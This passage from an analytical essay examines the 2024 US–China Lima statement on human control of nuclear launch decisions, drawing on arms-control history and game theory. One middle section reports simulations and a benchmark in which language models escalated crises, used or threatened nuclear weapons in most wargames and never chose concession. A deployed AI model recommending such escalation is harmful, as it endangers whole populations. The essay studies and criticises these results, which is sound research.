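Petrov's job was to judge the warning before it reached the leadership. The final decision was not his to make, although people often cite him as proof that a human must make it. A government could replace the officer in his post with software and still comply with the wording of the Lima sentence, but it would break the promise to involve humans in every step. Much of the detail in the story comes from Petrov's own recollections, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm anyway once the radars showed nothing.

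A separate check also exposed an American false alarm. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a large Soviet attack because human error had put data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers caught the mistake because they could check the satellites and radars directly, and they found no missiles.

A rough calculation shows how much such a check can add. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the actual chance of attack on an ordinary day is certainly small. The system would produce about 100 false alarms for every real one, so any single alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

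Suppose there were a second system, just as good, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so an alarm from both would be real about 91% of the time. If the same software processed both sets of data, their mistakes could coincide, and the chance that a double alarm was real could fall back towards 1%. The leader would see two confirmations either way. A real attack is more likely in a crisis, which makes all alarms more credible, including false ones.

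### The King's College London simulations

Evidence about what AI might advise in a crisis comes mostly from games between language models. In the best-known recent example, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games across seven scenarios. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

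Payne's study, which news reports often cite for the claim that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, uses that percentage for two different counts. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another, it is the share that "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher on Payne's numbered ladder. In a set of 21 games, 95% means 20 games.

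The higher count can include games without a nuclear strike. The step at 450 is a limited strike on a military target, and the steps at 575 and 725 are larger attacks. The steps at 850 and 950 are a threat against cities and a final warning, neither of which requires firing a weapon. A game would therefore count towards the 95% if a model jumped straight to the threat at 850. Payne reports that a state made strategic threats three times without the full consequences in the game, which under his rules means that neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The number of games with a strike may therefore be somewhat lower than 20, though it was clearly high.

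The coverage mixed up the counts. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% as the figure for signalling in its headline, then quotes Payne giving the same figure for tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported the use of at least one tactical weapon in 20 of 21 matches. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75%, which matches neither count in the paper.

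Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Payne sometimes wrote as if GPT had been willing to wage all-out war. It also points out that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not respond to the accident. Both criticisms are fair, but choosing a campaign of several nuclear strikes was still not cautious.

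The rules and scenarios also favoured escalation. Territory went to whichever side had escalated further on that turn, and the higher strategic threats earned their full territorial value only after a player had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. In another, they were told that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model playing to win therefore had good reasons to escalate that a real leader would not have, since holding more territory after a nuclear exchange would not make a real leader the winner.

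Some results are harder to attribute to the rules alone. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when losing. After nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but the change is large enough to show that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

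### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, instead of running games. Of these scenarios, 76 concerned escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the developers of military command tools.

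In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that included either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached 450 or higher in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its benchmark answers. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably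 comes from the rules, the scenarios and the way each move in a game provokes the next.

For decision support, the benchmark's consistency results matter more than its average rates. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the escalation prompts, one model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations, so a president who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency was not a sign of restraint.

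The country making the decision had a larger effect than the added sentences. Across all models, the nuclear share was about 31% when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was. The sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some states plan to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. When China was deciding, a quarter of the answers in a follow-up check mentioned its no-first-use policy.

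### From language models to command systems

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had trouble reproducing the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their wargame, in which two nuclear-armed states faced a border crisis and the AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

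They ran each version only a few times. Their game also lacked the menu of moves in Payne's and, at first, the assigned goals, so they could not tell which difference mattered. But their result casts doubt on the idea that language models have a fixed tendency to choose nuclear war. Other researchers attribute the models' escalation to their training data, which contains a lot of writing about deterrence and coercion. Training methods may matter too. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models in a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues was the only one whose developers had not adjusted it using human feedback. Fujimoto and Benz reported that greater reasoning ability did not reduce the risk in tests by Xu and colleagues.

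Running more games would not settle all of this. League and Dawson compare repeated tests of one model to weighing meat on a faulty scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. To find the error, researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, and there is no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war between great powers. The benchmark has no human answers either, so nobody can say whether experts would have threatened nuclear force more or less often than the models did. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In the Livermore analysts' Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

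These studies can show that a model's advice changes with its instructions, with a deadline or simply from one run to the next, which is useful to know before anyone puts a similar model in a planning office. But a military would give its system different data, instructions and limits, so the studies cannot show how a real command system would behave. They are even weaker evidence about missile warning, where the software would sort infrared and radar signals and might not be a language model. No human leader in any of the studies received the advice and decided whether to follow it.

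"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he is concerned that militaries already use models to advise human strategists and will do so more as the models improve. The Lima sentence prohibits letting a model decide to launch nuclear weapons and does not cover this advisory use.

### The case for AI in warning systems

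A ban on AI in every step before a launch decision could also make the decision worse. RSIS reported that the United States, Britain and France said they could not support resolution 80/23 because its text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications. Software could help considerably by sorting sensor data faster, which would save the leader time, and by detecting a failing sensor or recognising a pattern that had caused false alarms before. People make mistakes too, and an officer who is tired or under pressure is a less reliable safeguard.

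RSIS argues that fast AI output would shorten the time for human deliberation, but speed alone would not do this, because AI cannot make a missile fly faster. The time would shrink if governments used the speed to plan for quicker launches, or if commanders felt they had to act as soon as the AI finished. AI could give a leader more time if the government kept the minutes it saves for deliberation.

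Accuracy is a harder problem, because an AI system learns from examples and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to rely on simulations and data from missile tests, and RSIS warns that a system that performs well in simulations may perform poorly in actual operations. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignored certain threats. Another approach may be the one Soviet engineers took after the 1983 false alarm. They reduced the problem by comparing the satellites' reports with those of a satellite in a different orbit, which gave officers a separate view of the same place.

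AI would be most useful as an extra check alongside the others. A government could, for example, use it to look for reasons why an alarm might be false, while requiring people to confirm any attack using separate sensors. The software might wrongly dismiss a real attack, but that mistake would be less dangerous for a country whose forces can survive a first strike, as the United States says its forces can, because its leader could wait. A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground would find the delay more dangerous and would be more tempted to let the software raise the alarm as well. Using the software only to question alarms, or also to raise them, would comply with the Lima sentence.

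## What the commitment cost each side

A government that makes a public promise may have to give up a weapon or system, lose the freedom to change course later, give away something it could have traded, or lose the trust of other governments or its own citizens if it breaks the promise. The Lima commitment leaves almost every use of AI open except making the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither the United States nor China gave up much capability or freedom. China had more bargaining leverage to lose, because Washington had been asking for the commitment and Beijing had been withholding it.

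### Capability

Neither government is known to have given up a system that it had or was building. The Edge Singapore reported that Sullivan presented the statement as acknowledging the two countries' lead in AI rather than responding to an immediate danger.

The United States gave up almost no capability by making the commitment, because it had already adopted a wider policy in 2022. After the two governments failed to reach a deal at Woodside, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* pointed out that, because of this policy, the United States would not have had to "give up" anything in a deal with China.

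It is harder to judge what China gave up. In June, The Washington Times (2024) wrote that nobody outside China knew how it would use AI in nuclear command and control. Still, Chinese leaders were unlikely to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. For decades they kept most warheads in storage, away from the missiles, which made a launch slower but gave them more control. Since they would not leave assembled weapons with their own missile crews, they would have had little reason to let software decide whether to fire them.

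China's new silos and higher readiness weaken this argument, because a force that can fire quickly must keep warheads on its missiles. But they suggest that China wants to be able to launch sooner after a leader's order, which is different from wanting to launch without one. China probably also gave up almost no capability, though this is less certain than for the United States.

### Freedom of action and section 1638

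Either government could abandon the Lima commitment by announcing a new policy. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), on the Woodside summit, noted that under American law a president arguably cannot make the kind of commitment then under discussion without Congress. The Lima commitment was a political statement, so Biden could make it without a vote in Congress and his successor could drop it the same way.

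Congress did write a related policy into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the provision, which has two parts.

The first part is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. Congress wrote that AI could help secure strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve models of how weapons work. It added that the military must take particular care not to let these tools make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

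The second part states that it is American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This covers a different step from the Lima sentence, because Congress assumed that the president makes the decision and wanted people to act in carrying it out, including the crews who launch the missiles.

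The FY2025 NDAA provision contains no penalty, reporting duty or ban on spending. It says only what "should not" happen, and the Pentagon had already published a policy in 2022. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, therefore overstates its effect in claiming that it ensures final authorisation stays with a human, and its novelty in calling it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode was right that Congress left room for AI in early warning.

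A president who wanted an automated launch system would now have to explain why he was departing from a policy set in statute, and members of Congress could cite the text against him. This small loss of freedom comes from the American law and would exist without the Lima statement. Xi faces no similar constraint because, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, he could change Chinese practice without a public vote and probably without public notice.

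### Bargaining position

The United States may have settled for less than it wanted. In June 2023, Sullivan announced that the administration would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, according to The Seattle Times' *U.S. will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Lima statement comes close to that but covers only two countries. By mid-2024 the American goal was wider, and The Washington Times described it as a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop for action related to nuclear command and control. If American negotiators ask for the wider commitment again, their Chinese counterparts can reply that both presidents have already approved a narrower one.

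China gave up a bargaining chip, agreeing to something Washington publicly wanted and receiving nothing visible in return. Its own priority was fairly clearly export controls. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to those controls (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). But Tarun Chhabra, one of the American co-chairs in Geneva, said a month after the talks that they were not a venue for negotiating what he called technology protection measures.

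Xi got no relief from US chip export controls in Lima, so if Beijing had hoped to trade the statement for chips, it failed. The Public's Radio reported that Xi criticised the controls in his opening remarks and that Sullivan said Biden's team was urging the next administration to keep them. Beijing may have gained something less visible, such as a calm last meeting with Biden or credit with countries that worry about AI in nuclear forces.

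China, unlike the United States, also risked straining its relations with Russia, which had opposed similar language. Sullivan wrote in his 2026 essay that bilateral talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. This is an American official's view, and no public Russian reaction shows how much the statement strained relations, if at all.

### Reputation

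A broken promise damages a government's reputation only if others find out and agree that it was broken. Both conditions would be hard to meet. As Sullivan argued, algorithms and their capabilities are much harder to count and assess than missiles and warheads, which have signatures that an inspector or satellite can detect. An outsider might be unable to tell a program that advises a leader from one that decides for him. Even if documents leaked, the government could deny breaking its promise.

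The United States is more likely than China to be caught breaking the commitment, because Congress holds hearings on its nuclear programmes, government auditors examine them and journalists write about them. But the Lima sentence added little to what it would lose, since breaking its 2022 promise would already have done most of the damage. China could lose more if caught, because the promise was new for it and the discovery of an automatic launch system would also hurt its claim to be the restrained nuclear power, which it has based on no first use since 1964.

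### Why China held out

If the commitment was so easy to make, Beijing's long refusal is puzzling. Before the Woodside summit, press reports predicted a pledge on nuclear command, but the two presidents did not make one. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, according to Lawfare. In June 2024, Chhabra publicly confirmed that China did not accept the American position.

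The Washington Times reported that this refusal came at the Geneva talks, which is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report that those talks were not believed to have covered nuclear weapons decisions. Chhabra's quoted words show that China disagreed, but not where it had said so.

China's general resistance to nuclear arms talks explains much of the delay. The Pentagon expected the Chinese arsenal to reach as many as 1,500 weapons by 2035, and Chinese officials refused to discuss limits on it. Sullivan announced the AI proposal in the same 2023 speech in which he renewed the effort to bring China into arms control, so Chinese officials had reason to see the proposal as a way to draw them into arms control. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that Beijing avoided any discussion suggesting it was prepared to limit its build-up, but he thought it might discuss other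 nuclear issues, including AI.

The outcome fits that account. The Lima sentence committed neither side to further nuclear talks, so China could accept it without discussing the subject it wanted to avoid. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, noted that formal arms control negotiations were still not expected soon.

Chinese officials also distrusted the offer because it came from the United States. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Lawfare suggested another explanation, reactive devaluation, which is the psychological tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. The American position may have added to the distrust, since Washington was offering to do only what it had already promised, and Chinese officials could ask why it wanted their agreement so badly.

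Beijing still distrusted Washington in November 2024, so distrust explains its earlier hesitation better than its change of mind. According to the Chinese readout from Lima, Xi warned that America would harm its own image if it always said one thing and did another. The Lowy Institute analysis attributed this partly to frustration with the Biden administration.

A more worrying possibility is that China wanted to keep its options open for assured retaliation, the ability to strike back after any attack. AI could search large amounts of sensor data for mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea, according to testimony to a US congressional commission on China. Chinese military writings also include warnings that AI could weaken the country's nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its leaders and most of its missiles in one attack might want software to speed up warning, keep communications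 working or, at the extreme, launch the surviving missiles.

Most of those options remained open after Lima, because the sentence restricts only the final decision. Concern about retaliation would therefore be a much stronger reason to resist the wider American formula than to resist the Lima wording. Beijing may have refused the wider formula and accepted when Washington asked for the Lima wording instead, but this is a guess without the negotiating drafts.

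China's preference for its own no-first-use proposal has the least evidence behind it. No first use is compatible with human control, though discussing who decides to use nuclear weapons could distract from whether anyone should strike first. China accepted the Lima sentence without getting any mention of no first use in return, so if it had been holding out for one, it dropped that demand.

The most likely main reason is reluctance to enter nuclear talks, strengthened by distrust. Chinese agencies may also have had no agreed position, because the two governments had hardly discussed military AI before 2023. None of these explanations requires a secret plan to automate a launch.

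### When cheap talk informs

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such a statement can still be worth believing, depending on what the speaker would gain from misleading the listener. The words do not directly change what anyone gains or loses, but people act on them, and those actions can matter a great deal.

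Farrell and Rabin give the example of a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. If a low-ability worker would be miserable in a demanding job, Sally has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can safely take her word. If instead the demanding job pays better and the employer cannot easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

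By this test, the Lima sentence was not very informative. A government that planned to automate its launches would usually also want its rival to think a human remained in charge, because the rival might otherwise automate too. The exception is a government that wanted to deter a first strike with an automatic response. It would want its enemies to know about the system, and denying it would undermine the deterrent. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so a government that builds such a system may not behave this way.

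*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication that is neither fully honest nor useless. In its model, a sender has information that a receiver needs, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. When their preferences differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their preferences, the more the sender can credibly reveal.

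Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and she always wants the employer to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. If she named an exact figure, she would inflate it, the employer would discount it, and she would inflate it further. But she can credibly tell the employer whether her ability is above or below 0.3.

The employer would assume the middle of the range, which is 0.15 if Sally says "below" and 0.65 if she says "above". If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants the employer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. She does better by saying "below" if her ability is lower and "above" if it is higher, so she never gains by lying. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work, and the employer would learn nothing from what she said.

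A vague statement can be credible where a precise one would not be. "Human control over the decision" is vague, but this reasoning applies only if governments with different intentions would choose different statements. If nearly all of them would sign the same sentence, a signature reveals very little about a government's intentions.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before Lima an American analyst saw a 60% chance that China would keep the launch decision with a human even under severe pressure. The analyst also believed that every government that would do this would sign the Lima sentence, but so would 90% of the governments that would automate the decision if pressed hard enough.

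In 100 comparable cases, 60 governments would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and all 60 would sign. Of the other 40, 36 would also sign. An analyst who saw a signature would therefore put the chance that the government would keep its word at 60 out of 96, or 62.5%. A year of diplomacy would have raised that estimate by 2.5 percentage points, from 60%.

Now suppose that a costlier pledge, perhaps one that let foreign experts examine parts of the command system, drew only 30% of the governments that would automate. There would then be 12 signatures from that group and 72 in total. The belief would rise to 60 divided by 72, or 0.83. Only the willingness of the other governments to sign has changed:

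| Share of the other governments that sign | Belief after a signature |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.625 |
| 60% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.94 |

These figures are based on the assumption that any government that would keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons would also sign a commitment to do so. Beijing's probable reasons for refusing in 2023 and 2024 suggest that this assumption is wrong. A government can refuse because it distrusts the United States or doesn't want nuclear talks, whatever its view of automation. If the assumption were right, a refusal would prove that a government was willing to automate the decision, and China's refusals would have been very alarming.

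If such reasons instead kept 30% of the governments in the first group from signing, and 63% of the others signed, a signature would still raise the analyst's belief to 0.625, but a refusal would lower it only to about 0.55. With these numbers, the analyst should have worried a little about China's resistance and felt a little better after the Lima meeting.

A pledge that required inspections would have the same problem, because governments with good intentions might refuse them on the grounds that inspectors could learn how to attack the command system. If only 60% of these governments signed, along with 30% of the others, a signature would raise the estimated probability that a government has good intentions to 0.75 instead of 0.83. The pledge would still be more informative than the Lima sentence, but fewer governments would make it.

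### Sunk costs and tied hands

A costly signal is an act or promise that would be too burdensome for a government that lacked the stated intention. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by taking on the burden in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff.

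Biden and Xi spent no money on the commitment they made in Lima, changed no equipment, and took on little political risk. They made it in public, but American voters had shown little sign that they would punish a president over the design of a warning system, and Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out. Other senior Communist Party members could hold a broken promise against him, though outsiders would probably not see them do so.

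Any friction with Russia would have harmed China as soon as Beijing published the sentence, and the harm would have been the same whether or not China intended to keep a human in charge. Accepting that harm could show Washington that Xi wanted a stable relationship, but it would reveal almost nothing about how China would launch its missiles.

To send a credible signal about human control, a government would have to do something that would hurt it more if it planned to automate launches. Congress could prohibit spending on any system able to launch without a human order, which would take money only from a president who planned to build one. China could let American officers watch an exercise in which its commanders had to confirm an order by hand. Neither step would be conclusive, because a government could build a second system in secret, though keeping it hidden would take resources.

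### Depth

Compliance with the Lima commitment would be weak evidence of cooperation even if outsiders could observe it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states may keep their agreements because they mostly choose ones that are easy to keep. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually comply and need little enforcement.

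Downs and colleagues compared this with a school board member who cuts the local orchestra's rehearsals, finds that it makes no more mistakes in concert than an orchestra in a district that kept them, and concludes that rehearsals do not help. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Treaties also differ in difficulty, which Downs and colleagues measured by depth, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

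Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each punishes the other's cheating by raising tariffs again. Threatening to do so for two periods is enough to hold both to a 5% cut. Threatening to do so permanently can hold them to a cut of about 37%, the largest that any threat of this kind can sustain.

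Their examples from arms control included several shallow agreements. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level. SALT II, signed in 1979, reduced the permitted number of launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and governments broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan violated the treaty systematically and often in secret.

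One counterexample is the START treaty, which required large cuts in strategic nuclear weapons without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledged this but doubted that the cooperation was as deep as it looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed.

Downs and colleagues proposed measuring an agreement's depth by comparing it either with conditions when states signed it or with the direction in which they were already moving. By this measure, the Lima statement had no depth for the United States, which had already promised more. For China it was shallow unless Beijing had been planning an automated launch system, and nothing public shows that it had. The statement's depth could change even if its wording does not. If missiles leave less time for warning and software becomes more reliable, a government may want to automate a decision that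 it does not want to automate now. Keeping the promise would then require restraint, and the first two years of compliance cannot show whether a government would exercise it.

### When both sides want the same thing

Statements that require no sacrifice and carry no penalty if broken can still help two governments that want the same outcome but cannot reach it without knowing what the other will do. In the simplest example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. If Susan says she is going to the second one, Roberto should believe her, because she has no reason to mislead him. Once he believes her, she will want to go there because he will be there too. Her message therefore commits her without a contract or a fine for not turning up.

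Some nuclear questions are coordination problems, which two governments can solve by talking because neither gains by announcing the wrong procedure. If both want to avoid an accidental war, they may care less about which phone line they use during a false alarm than about both answering the same one. Similarly, they may care less about the form of notice they give before a missile test than about agreeing on one. When Sullivan called in 2023 for an agreement with China on advance notice, the United States already had one with Russia.

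Keeping the launch decision human is somewhat harder, because each government may want to do so only if the other does. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this problem with two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. Both do best by hunting stag together, but a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag, so a promise to hunt stag is not fully credible. The economist Robert Aumann thought such a promise would achieve nothing, but Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a good deal.

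With these payoffs, a hunter should hunt stag only if the chance that the other will do so is above 7 in 8, or 0.875. At that chance, hunting stag, which is worth 9 times the chance, equals hunting rabbits, which is worth 7 plus the chance. If governments faced the same payoffs, neither the 0.625 from the Lima sentence nor the 0.83 from the more demanding pledge would be enough. A little reassurance matters most when the two sides already almost trust each other. An analyst who put the chance at 0.87, for example, would raise it to about 0.88 after the easily given signature, which is above the threshold.

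Cheap talk can help people cooperate, at least in laboratory games. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment in which people played three simple games with no information about their opponents, after cheap talk, or after seeing what their opponents had done in the previous round. Both talk and observation led to more cooperation and better coordination than no information, and which worked better depended on the game. The results may not apply to governments with nuclear weapons, which face much higher stakes than the players did.

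Promises alone fail when each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Handing the final launch decision to a machine probably does not have that structure. A country whose forces can survive a first strike gains little from a machine that launches without human approval, and it risks a mistaken launch. Its leaders would want to keep the decision even if their rival had given it up. A country that doubts its forces would survive is closer to the position of the hunters in a stag hunt, who do best by cooperating if they expect each other to do the same. Knowing that its rival also keeps a human in charge could make it more willing to wait.

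In the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons, each military may want software that finds an enemy's missiles faster or shortens an attack plan, whether or not the other has it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) described the US–China talks of 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to make rivals less opaque and help them communicate, and noted that they would not change the balance of AI power. Words alone could help two governments keep a commitment they both already want to keep, but they are much less likely to make either government give up software it thinks would help it win a war.

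## Whether the statement shows that AI risk can be separated from rivalry

An easy promise can still set a precedent. In Lima, Sullivan presented the sentence on nuclear weapons as a sign that the two governments could manage serious risks while they competed. He repeated this in his 2026 essay, though he conceded that the sentence might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". This is a claim of separability, meaning that rivals can cooperate on an AI risk while their wider competition continues. People who make this claim may mean that cooperation can survive bad relations, that it can proceed without affecting the race for better AI, or that it can work without trust.

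### Climate, capability and trust

AI risk is separable from the diplomatic climate if two governments can keep cooperating on it when relations turn bad, for instance after one imposes sanctions or the other breaks off military talks.

An AI risk is separable from rivalry if the United States and China can reduce it without changing which country has the better AI. They could do so by exchanging methods for testing models. A limit on the computing power used to train models would affect the rivalry, because it would slow whichever country wanted to train the larger one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a later understanding between Trump and Xi as separable in this way, saying it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

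Separability from distrust means that they can cooperate even though neither believes the other's promises and neither can check them.

The Lima statement is mainly evidence of the diplomatic climate. It didn't interfere with the competition over AI capability, but only because it put no limit on developing AI. It was also a poor test of whether an agreement can hold despite distrust, since neither government had much to gain by breaking it.

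### The argument from Lima

The argument for separability has four premises:

1. Biden and Xi were in open dispute in Lima over chip export controls, Taiwan, cyberattacks and Russia.
2. They agreed on human control of nuclear decisions anyway.
3. Neither gave the other a concession in return.
4. Other AI risks are similar enough for the two governments to handle them in the same way.

If all four claims are true, Washington and Beijing can work on AI risk without first settling their disputes. But the first three concern only one risk and one meeting. Any wider lesson from Lima depends on the fourth, which has the least support.

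### The disputes in the room

Both governments made their quarrels public. Xi criticised the export controls in front of reporters before the talks began. In the transcript, Biden (2024), *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*, Xi rejects "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Sullivan told reporters afterwards that Biden had defended the policy again in the meeting.

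Biden called for an end to "destabilizing" Chinese military activity around Taiwan, according to the White House. Xi described Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, as a separatist and urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence "unequivocally", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He listed Taiwan first among four red lines. The others were democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development.

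Biden also raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence of such attacks. Biden objected to China's support for Russia's defence industry and condemned North Korea for sending thousands of troops to Russia. Xi called China's position on Ukraine "fair and square".

This shows that the two leaders were in dispute, but not that relations were bad by recent standards, since governments can hold long-standing grievances during a fairly cooperative phase. American and Chinese leaders had restated most of these positions at one summit after another, and neither government broke anything off in Lima because of them. Sullivan said the atmosphere was not markedly different from that at the two leaders' earlier meetings in Bali and at Woodside.

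### A year of repaired contacts

The statement came at the end of a cooperative phase. China had suspended high-level military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore them, according to the United States Institute of Peace's analysis of the Lima meeting. In November 2024, Xi said that the two governments had restarted or established more than 20 channels of communication, and Biden spoke in his opening remarks in Lima of progress on military contacts, cooperation against illegal drugs and the AI talks.

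Contacts had become even closer in the months before Lima. Sullivan went to Beijing in late August 2024 and met General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, whom American officials rarely saw. In September the American and Chinese commanders responsible for the western Pacific spoke by video.

A sceptic can read the Lima statement as evidence that cooperation on AI depends on good relations. If the two governments had to spend a year rebuilding contacts before they could agree on one sentence, they might not have been able to agree on it in the winter after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

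The best reply is that the thaw was limited. Washington didn't relax its chip controls or change its policy on Taiwan, and Beijing kept supporting Russia. The two governments had restored channels for talks without settling their disagreements. They may have needed those channels to negotiate the AI sentence, but they could agree on it while remaining rivals. The Lima meeting supports this weaker form of separability fairly well, though Sullivan's admirers might want a stronger one.

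### The July 2024 suspension

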